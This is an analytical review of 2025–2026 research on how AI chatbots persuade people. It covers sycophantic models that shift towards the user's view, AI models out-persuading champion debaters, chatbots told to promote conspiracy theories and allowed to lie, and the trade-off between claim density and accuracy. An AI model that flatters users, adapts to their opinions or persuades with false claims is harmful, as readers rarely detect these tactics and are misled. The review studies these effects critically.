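Kelley and Riedl's 2026 preprint *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs* reports that personalising a model increases its emotional alignment with the user, while the effect on its independence of judgment depends on the model's role. Models may therefore yield to users more readily in some settings than in others, and results from 2022 do not show how far current models shift their political positions.

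Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how people respond to a model that shifts towards their opinion. They had 224 Americans from Prolific discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, a topic on which opinion is divided but not strongly partisan. Every conversation began with a neutral overview. After participants gave their opinion, one version of the model emphasised only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while the other kept presenting both sides. Half of each group got a warm model that praised them, and the rest got one with a neutral, professional tone.

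| Model's tone | Perceived authenticity if the model adapted (1 to 7) | Perceived authenticity if it stayed balanced (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found the model less authentic when it both praised them and shifted to their opinion. A model that shifted to their opinion without praising them seemed more authentic to them than one that stayed balanced. In Sun and Wang's statistical analysis, people who found the model more authentic also tended to trust it more. Perceived authenticity was not randomly assigned, so the evidence that it increased trust is weaker than the evidence in the table.

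The experiment is small, and the interaction in the table is only modestly significant. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary model 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81. A replication with a clearer difference in tone would be useful, preferably on a question such as abortion.

The balanced model also provoked more irritation and fault-finding than the one that adapted. Balanced answers did well in PARETO, but its raters were reading replies to other people's questions. People may respond less well to balance in their own conversations. Someone who has just explained why she distrusts self-driving cars may take a list of their benefits as a sign that the chatbot wasn't listening.

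### What agreement from a chatbot is worth

The likelihood ratio shows why a model that adapts deserves less trust when it agrees. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a factual claim, such as that extra patrols reduce killings, and says so before asking a chatbot about it. An independent adviser might agree with her 70% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong. A sycophantic one might agree 95% of the time if she is right and 85% of the time if she is wrong. These figures are invented. Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and agreement changes them as follows:

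independent adviser: 1.5 × (0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 3.5, a probability of 78%

sycophantic adviser: 1.5 × (0.95 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 1.68, a probability of 63%

Agreement from the sycophantic model should hardly change her confidence. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will end up 15 percentage points too sure, even if her original opinion was well calibrated. Disagreement, however, becomes more informative. If the model contradicts her, her odds should fall to 1.5 × (0.05 ÷ 0.15) = 0.5, a probability of 33%, because a model that agrees so readily would rarely disagree without good reason.

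People seem to react in the opposite way. Eder and colleagues' participants trusted the model more when it agreed with them, and Sun and Wang's participants found agreement more authentic when it came without flattery. Open praise gives users a reason to be suspicious that they don't get from a calm, professional answer that has quietly shifted to their side, even though that answer's agreement is worth no more.

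Whether a chatbot seems to share a reader's values is no better a guide for judging its answer, because a chatbot that adopts each user's values would have seemed just as like-minded to her opponent.

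## Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In each, a partner tried to change the participant's mind. The researchers did not say whether the partner was a person or an AI, so participants had little to judge besides what the partner wrote. The main result is that AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. People also hardly noticed when their partner's claims were false. The researchers released the study in June 2026 and later revised it.

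### Ten policies and their costs

The researchers recruited the audience on Prolific between October 2025 and May 2026 and asked about ten British policies. Each policy was presented as a statement that named a drawback, such as that the UK should let in more immigrants even if public services come under strain. The other nine policies were returning historic objects taken from other countries, abolishing the two-child limit on benefits, keeping the monarchy, legalising physician-assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s, backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory, punishing protesters who block roads more harshly, protecting controversial speech at universities, and raising the state pension age.

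People here had to read about a policy's possible downsides before they could agree with it, while readers of the invented answer about police patrols did not. Facts could still change people's minds, for instance by convincing them that the strain on services would be small.

Each person rated their agreement with three items from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Each person then had a conversation of two to ten turns, typically lasting 14 minutes, in which their partner argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, adjusting for the issue and for people's starting opinions.

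### The human opposition

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told all of them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments comparing types of appeal.

The human persuaders had several advantages. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. Another group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary Prolific users who competed in a tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which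 grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
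| The same debaters after coaching (43) | £30 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, because a group average can hide a few exceptional individuals. None was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than the AI. Because a typical persuader had only 8 to 25 conversations, the researchers adjusted unusual scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were nominally above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that the researchers would expect by chance.

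Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Some would have switched to support when rating the policy a second time even without a conversation, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

On average, opponents with strong motives to resist did not harden their positions. David Rand, a senior author of earlier experiments on AI and voters, similarly told the news agency AFP that those results went against the view that motivated reasoning makes people ignore facts that conflict with their identities (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). But opponents may still have thought worse of the arguments than supporters did, as in Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment.

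In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had seven years' experience of raising money for the charity. The AI was more than three times as effective, so its advantage extends beyond survey answers to small donations of real money.

### An AI slowed to human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers tested whether these differences explained the AI's lead by trying to improve the debaters' performance and, separately, to handicap the AI.

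For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +2.5.

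The handicapped AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day to bring the overall average into line:

new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

For example, if a third of the conversations were complete and the AI had averaged 60 words, the next target would be (51 − 20) ÷ (2/3), or about 46 words.

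Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The slowed AI did 4.2 points worse than the same AI at full speed.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the slowed AI was less persuasive because it conveyed less information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. An automated system identified the claims in every message and checked them by searching the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits.

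Across the human groups and AI models in the first two studies, claim density predicted persuasive effect very closely, accounting for 89% of the variation (R² = 0.89). The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling went with about the same gain in persuasion. Judging by the AI at its two speeds, that gain was roughly 2.6 points. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders.

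This explanation is uncertain because the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once, and any of the three could have made the difference. Long replies, for example, may persuade because they look thorough. *Just the Facts* (2026) separated length from claims in a study of chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories, but the debate experiment had no such comparison. In the conspiracy study, an instruction to be concise cut the AI's words by 52% but its claims by only about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. An instruction to avoid facts left 829 words but only 7.1 claims.

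The correlation also rests on only 13 conditions, each represented by a single average. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations, so a close fit among the averages does not mean that claim density predicts how much any one person's views will change. The researchers report an equally close fit among the human groups alone, but the two studies had only four such groups, and four unrelated points would fit a line that well about 6% of the time.

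The researchers' own figures raise a third problem. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. So the debaters got the same effect with fewer than half as many claims and in shorter conversations (4.7 turns against 6.4). Claim density may explain much of the AI's lead at full speed, but the debaters were also persuading people in some other way.

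### What the audience noticed

After each conversation, people rated their partner. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. They also felt less well understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4). But the slowed AI seemed more human to them, by 7.5 points.

The AI was therefore less persuasive when it seemed more human, so it is unlikely that people changed their minds because the AI passed for a person. Perceived argument quality and attitude change also fell together in this study, whereas they diverged in Eder and colleagues' study. Annoyance at waiting a minute and a half for a couple of sentences could explain some of the lower ratings, but it would presumably have hurt enjoyment most, which didn't happen.

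People valued information but were very poor at telling whether it was true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Yet the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05), accounting for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were as strongly associated with feeling informed as true claims were.

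This is bad judging if the standard is accuracy about factual premises, but it was not necessarily careless. In a typical conversation, the full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In a 14-minute conversation, that leaves the reader six minutes to write her own replies and think about 37 claims, or less than ten seconds per claim. Even with more time, she could not tell from the sentence alone that a figure for how many people still work at 68 was made up.

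The true correlation is probably a little higher than 0.05. An automated fact-checker makes mistakes, and people's ratings of their partner are also imprecise. Both kinds of noise pull a correlation towards zero. The standard correction is:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If each measure had a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10, which is still very weak. Some false claims are also trivial errors, such as a wrong date, that few people would call making things up. The evidence for the link with feeling informed is weaker because nobody assigned the false claims at random. A model that gets more facts wrong may also write with more detail or confidence, and people may have been responding to the detail or confidence instead.

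For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was instructed to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. Conspiracy theories mostly concern questions of fact, so it is easier to call these responses a failure of judgment than it would be if the arguments were about the monarchy or assisted suicide.

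The damage was limited mostly by things outside the reader's control. When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect on people who had already heard the false case. More encouragingly, when participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking improved the posts a great deal, whereas promoting the theory had little effect, perhaps because people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe.

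Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, is more hopeful. In comments quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he calls fact-based persuasion good news for human reasonableness. He argues that if an AI needs evidence to persuade people, reality limits what it can persuade them of. People do seem to want reasons and to respond to them, but that limit holds only if somebody catches invented evidence. The people in these conversations rarely did, so a persuader needs only claims that sound like evidence.

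Instructing a model to supply more facts can also make it less accurate. In an earlier experiment described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when its instructions favoured facts over tactics such as storytelling. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt from the same research with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 before. The study did not test the two models side by side, so the newer model is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the increase. If the number of claims per message keeps rising, readers will have even less time to consider each one.

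People would not necessarily be better informed without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much human political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so the effect on public knowledge depends on what the AI's arguments replace.

### Why more claims might persuade more

The researchers leave three explanations open. Each claim may give the reader another reason to agree. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one claim that matters to the reader. Or the reader may take the number of claims itself as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the claims are. These explanations imply very different things about how well the audience was judging.

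Bayes' rule shows how claims would add up. In an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that raising the pension age would save the state a lot of money. Suppose also that each claim is weak, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

12 claims: 0.25 × 1.1¹² ≈ 0.78, a probability of 44%

37 claims: 0.25 × 1.1³⁷ ≈ 8.5, a probability of 89%

Counting claims like this is reasonable when the source is honest and neutral, but it is a mistake when the source is an advocate, because the claims are not independent evidence. The researchers had told the AI which side to argue, and it could probably have listed dozens of claims for the other side just as quickly. The reader would then have heard about as many claims whether or not the conclusion was true, so their number is almost no evidence for it. She would do better to consider how good the best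 claims are and what the other side would reply.

If longer lists persuade because they are more likely to include a claim that addresses the reader's concern, that reflects better on the audience. Someone who opposes assisted suicide because she fears pressure on disabled people may be unmoved by a dozen claims about pain relief or public opinion, then change her mind because of one about safeguards. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of addressing a given reader's main concern. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, with 12 claims and 98% with 37. The gain shrinks as the list grows, which roughly matches the flattening curve in the data. This could also explain why the debaters succeeded with few claims, if skilled people are better at guessing which claim a listener needs, but the researchers did not test that.

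An older experiment supports the idea that the number of arguments works as a cue. In a 1984 paper, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported giving students either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments made more difference when the proposal would not affect the students, and their quality made more difference when it would. People with little at stake apparently took a long list as a sign of a good case. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants probably had little at stake in where museum objects end up, but more in the pension age. The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

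The finding on false claims fits all three explanations, not only the cue. A reader who cannot recognise a false claim will add it to the total, be moved by it because it answers her worry, or count it towards the length of the list. A better test would keep message length fixed and randomly replace some relevant claims with true but irrelevant ones. If the altered messages persuaded people equally well, the number of claims would be working as a cue.

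Knowledge of the issue seems to have reduced the AI's advantage a little. The AI led the humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the policy beforehand and by 7.0 among those who knew less. One would expect this if informed people are harder to impress with a stream of facts, but the AI kept most of its lead even among them.

### Five to ten months later

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. Vanguard reported that in the earlier experiments Rand described, about half the effect remained after one month in Britain and about a third in the United States.

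In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions based on a cue fade faster than opinions people have thought through, so the fading is some evidence that people were responding to the number of claims. But people also forget good reasons, and they would have heard opposing arguments in several months of news. Fading can also be good, since someone persuaded by an invented statistic is better off returning to her earlier view. But fading offers little protection in an election, because a campaign that reaches people in the last week needs the effect to last only a few days.

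The researchers paid English-speaking adults about £12 an hour to be the audience, each in conversation with an AI or a human. In the policy debates, people could take part up to five times, each time on a different policy. The researchers excluded people who failed a check that they were engaging with the task, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. In the first two studies, slightly fewer people dropped out of conversations with AI than with humans, but the AI was still more persuasive even under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

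The written format also suited the AI. Debaters train to speak, and canvassers usually meet people face to face, where tone of voice and rapport may help them. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to speech or video. They and Stafford doubt that people would often give a persuader 14 minutes of attention without pay. Stafford adds that people tend to resist persuasion and can choose whether to engage with it.

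## Facts, stories and appeals to feeling compared

The AI that out-persuaded the champion debaters was instructed to rely on information. Human campaigners often tell stories, appeal to shared values or try to make people angry instead. In most experiments facts have worked better than these methods, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people judged politics mainly by feeling. However, two recent OpenAI models did worse when researchers told them to concentrate on facts.

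### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. In late summer 2024 they recruited 2,306 Americans, who rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained it in writing. The researchers gave each explanation to a chatbot, which they randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates. Each conversation took about six minutes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the study, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

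Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that, in an American experiment, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. Chatbots that argued for a participant's own candidate strengthened that preference slightly. The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and the chatbots moved opponents by about ten points. Rand told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 Americans.

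In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe research in which chatbots persuaded people more when they discussed policies than when they discussed a candidate's personality. The researchers also looked for 27 persuasive strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. Emotional appeals, calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were less common and less persuasive.

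Those comparisons are correlational because each chatbot chose its strategies during the conversation. Lin and colleagues have better evidence from chatbots they instructed not to use facts, which were far less persuasive in both the Canadian and Polish elections.

### What Rand's claim leaves open

Rand uses these results to argue against motivated reasoning. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, similarly concludes that people do not reject evidence just because it contradicts their beliefs.

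But people engaged in motivated reasoning can underweight evidence without rejecting it outright. A Harris supporter who gives every pro-Trump claim half the weight it deserves will still move towards Trump, only less than she should. To detect this bias, researchers would have to see how she responds to equally strong evidence for Harris. Supporters in this experiment also heard from chatbots on their own side, but many had little room left to move and had probably heard the arguments before, so researchers cannot tell from their small shifts whether people weighed welcome and unwelcome facts alike.

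The smaller American effect has at least two possible explanations. Party loyalty may have made Americans resist, or they may have already known so much about Trump and Harris that six minutes added little. Americans are not hard to persuade in general, since chatbots in a smaller experiment with about 500 people moved opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics by roughly 10 to 14 points. People who knew less about politics also moved more. This fits both explanations, because less knowledgeable people had more to learn, and the most knowledgeable of Taber and Lodge's students were also the most biased.

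Evidence can also persuade people who do not judge it well. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Rand thinks this is probably because models reflect their training data, and right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, told Scientific American she was encouraged that evidence persuaded people better than emotion or group loyalty, but said that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are true.

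Harris supporters heard the less accurate case and were persuaded less than Trump supporters were. This is weak evidence that they spotted the errors, because people in the debate experiment rarely noticed false claims and the two groups of voters also differed in many other ways.

### Eight instructions for persuading people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a British study, compared the approaches directly by changing the AI's instructions. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults on Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

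In the police patrols example, an AI with the information prompt would cite crime figures and research, while one with the storytelling prompt might describe a family living on a violent street. Moral reframing ties the policy to a value the listener already holds. For someone who cares about equal treatment, the AI might argue that poor districts deserve as much protection as rich ones. In deep canvassing, a method from door-to-door campaigning, the AI would ask about the listener's views on the police before making its case.

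The basic prompt, which gave the models no strategy, moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and the information prompt moved them by 10.6. None of the other prompts beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points. These models were less persuasive when told to appeal to the listener's values, through moral reframing or deep canvassing, than when given the basic prompt.

This is evidence about how models carry out an instruction to use deep canvassing, and only indirectly about deep canvassing itself. A chatbot can't share experiences from its own life, as human canvassers can. Conversations also averaged only seven turns, so an AI that spent the first few asking questions had less time to argue. The main attraction of deep canvassing is lasting change, but opinions were rated straight after the conversation, so the ratings can't show which approach has the longest-lasting effect.

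Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims tended to persuade people more. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but with a wide uncertainty interval of 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% in the later debate experiment, which had far fewer conditions.

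### The cost in accuracy

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. It cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62% and raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25.

| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Claims per conversation | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | under 10 | under 8 | about 2 at most |
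| Information prompt | over 25 | about 16 | about 10 |

Rough calculations from averages suggest that the information prompt gave listeners about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy when they trained models to persuade. They built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the AI send that one. For two open-source Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

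The falsehoods may have been a by-product of the search for more facts rather than a cause of the persuasion. To test this, the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test barely changed accuracy. A second analysis offers better support because, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. This suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones.

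### Newer models and moral appeals

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le gave the same information prompt to newer models. In August and November 2025, they recruited 19,145 people on Prolific to consider two American policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for immigrants who are in the country illegally. They measured how much each chatbot raised the share of people taking its side, compared with a control group that mostly watched an unrelated video.

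| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

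The information prompt had no advantage on average across the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, which appeared with two versions of the model. In August, the gains for Claude and Grok were under one point, well within the margin of error, and the November estimates are less precise.

To see what the models had done differently, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare batches of conversations and propose strategies that might explain the results, which produced a list of ten. GPT-5.2 then rated each of 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on every strategy, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. With the plain prompt, models appealed more to morals and values, such as fairness and rights, and cited fewer sources and numbers. For GPT, this mix was the more persuasive one.

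That doesn't isolate the effect of the moral appeals, because with the plain prompt GPT-5 also stood out for urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition or calling a state representative. Of the ten strategies, calls to action had the strongest link with attitude change. Each extra point on the rating for calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more movement on a five-point scale, while each extra point for rebutting the participant was associated with 0.33 points less. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link with movement.

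Chen and colleagues warn against reading these links as causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has started to agree, and it has more to rebut when someone resists. Calls to action also persuaded people less than facts did in Lin and colleagues' conversations. The comparison between the two prompts is better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. It shows that an instruction to use facts no longer reliably makes a model more persuasive, perhaps because some models already use a better mixture without that instruction.

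### The same argument in four forms

Changing an AI's prompt changes what it claims as well as how it argues. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to vary the approach while keeping the core argument the same. In May 2024 they ran two online experiments with GPT-4, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on the place of teachers' own social and political views in the classroom. The AI always argued against the participant's position. The table lists its four approaches in the order of strength the researchers expected, weakest first.

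| Approach | Why it might persuade people |
|---|---|
| One general message | It gives strong arguments |
| One message tailored to the person | The arguments fit the reader's traits and beliefs |
| A six-turn conversation that argues directly | Replying makes people think harder about the arguments |
| A six-turn motivational interview | People find their own reasons to change, so they have less to resist |

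The prediction about conversation comes from Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which thinking an argument through makes it more persuasive. The prediction about motivational interviewing, a therapy technique, is based on motivated reasoning. If unwelcome arguments provoke counterarguments, a persuader might do better to ask questions and let people persuade themselves.

The first three approaches each moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on both topics, with no detectable differences between them, contrary to the predicted ranking. The experiments could only detect differences of at least about 1.5 to 2 points, so tailoring and conversation might still add a little. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues,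 2025) also found that a plain message was enough. In its three experiments with 4,829 people, reading AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

Motivational interviewing did worst, although it was designed to reduce people's defensiveness. It may have done badly because the interviewer offered no new information or arguments and worked only with what participants brought up themselves, so its failure is not clear evidence against motivated reasoning.

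The check on the other approaches was also fairly coarse. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each participant's messages in one sentence and found that the summaries overlapped closely across approaches. Messages with the same summary can still differ in the number or quality of their claims.

Tailoring added only 0.4 points in the British study, consistent with the results of Argyle and colleagues, but the two studies differ on conversation. In the British study, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. Length may explain the difference. The British conversations averaged nine minutes, while the American ones took a few minutes at most, which left less time to add facts to the original message. If so, conversation helps because it provides more information, and the thinking it provokes may matter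 less.

### Taking the facts out

*Just the Facts* has the cleanest test of whether facts are what make AI arguments persuasive, although it concerns conspiracy beliefs. In its main experiment, 1,290 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

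| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Its 3.8 points probably overstate the effect, because people in a second experiment who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their belief by 1.4 points. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 2.4 points for the last version and 9.5 for the standard one, so about a quarter of the effect remained without facts. This estimate is rough because the second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and different participants.

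Without facts to use, GPT-4 used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages in this version, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It was as warm as in the standard version. The experiment therefore comes close to a direct comparison of evidence and appeals to feeling, and evidence was much more persuasive.

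The comparison was not entirely fair. The instruction removed evidence, sources, counterarguments and reasoning all at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Chen and colleagues also object to the similar test in Lin and colleagues' study, because a model barred from using facts may argue worse in general. People may also be annoyed when a chatbot tells them a belief is false but won't explain why.

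A conspiracy theory is mainly a claim about what happened. Evidence that a steel frame can weaken in a fire bears directly on a theory about the twin towers, while evidence on police patrols supports only the factual part of the argument for having them. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that facts also matter in elections, where people's values are at stake, but they don't show that facts would have as large an advantage in arguments about abortion.

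### How many facts are enough

The brief version is harder to square with the idea that persuasion depends on claim density. It cut GPT-4's claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. In the debate experiment, each doubling of claims went with a gain of roughly 2.6 points, which implies a loss here of:

2.6 × log₂(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ≈ 1.5 points

The British study's figure of 0.30 points per claim implies a larger loss:

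0.30 × (26.2 − 17.7) ≈ 2.6 points

Brevity did no detectable harm. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the brief version did 2.7 points better than the standard one, with a margin of error from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. The loss implied by the debate experiment is only just within that range, and the loss implied by the British study is outside it.

The kind of claim may matter more than the number of claims. GPT-4 made roughly 12 specific factual claims per conversation in the standard version, about half of its total. It made about eight in the brief version and fewer than one in the version without facts. If a reader has already seen eight good pieces of evidence against her theory, four more may make little difference, but if she sees none, she has no reason to change her mind.

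This fits the suggestion that a long list of claims persuades because it is more likely to include the one a reader cares about. Participants had written out their reasons for believing the conspiracy theory, so GPT-4 could answer those reasons directly and needed fewer attempts. On policy questions, though, the British researchers gave some models participants' own explanations of their views, and this hardly made the models more persuasive. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few particular claims that an AI can rebut, whereas support for a policy may rest on a general sense of what matters, which leaves no single claim to rebut.

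### What facts can do to feelings

An AI that kept its stories but dropped its evidence lost most of its persuasive effect, at least when it argued in writing. This suggests that people's judgments are not driven mainly by emotion.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that chatbots did less well with storytelling, testimonials and attempts to stir anger than with calm discussion of evidence. Stories from people could have a different effect. A chatbot's testimonial is either second-hand or invented, and readers know it, so its weaker results are little evidence of how a council would respond to a mother describing how her son died.

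A calm tone may also affect people's feelings. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to be respectful, so voters received the facts together with courtesy, and Vargiu and Nai attribute some of the effect to civility. The conspiracy experiment suggests that warmth is not essential. When the researchers told GPT-4 to be brief or only to inform, it made much less effort to build rapport and was no less persuasive. But it was only less friendly, not rude, and an insulting AI might well have been less persuasive.

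Facts can also stir emotion. "Four boys under 16 died on this street last year" is frightening, and anyone can check it. Researchers who count claims would record it as information, and so would a model that rates conversations for evidence. So when facts persuade readers, that doesn't show that the readers judged the argument without emotion.

People's own accounts do not settle this either. After the conspiracy conversations, participants whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what had persuaded them. Most credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. But the question asked what it was "about the AI's comments" that had persuaded them, which drew their attention to the text, consisting largely of facts, rather than to their own mood.

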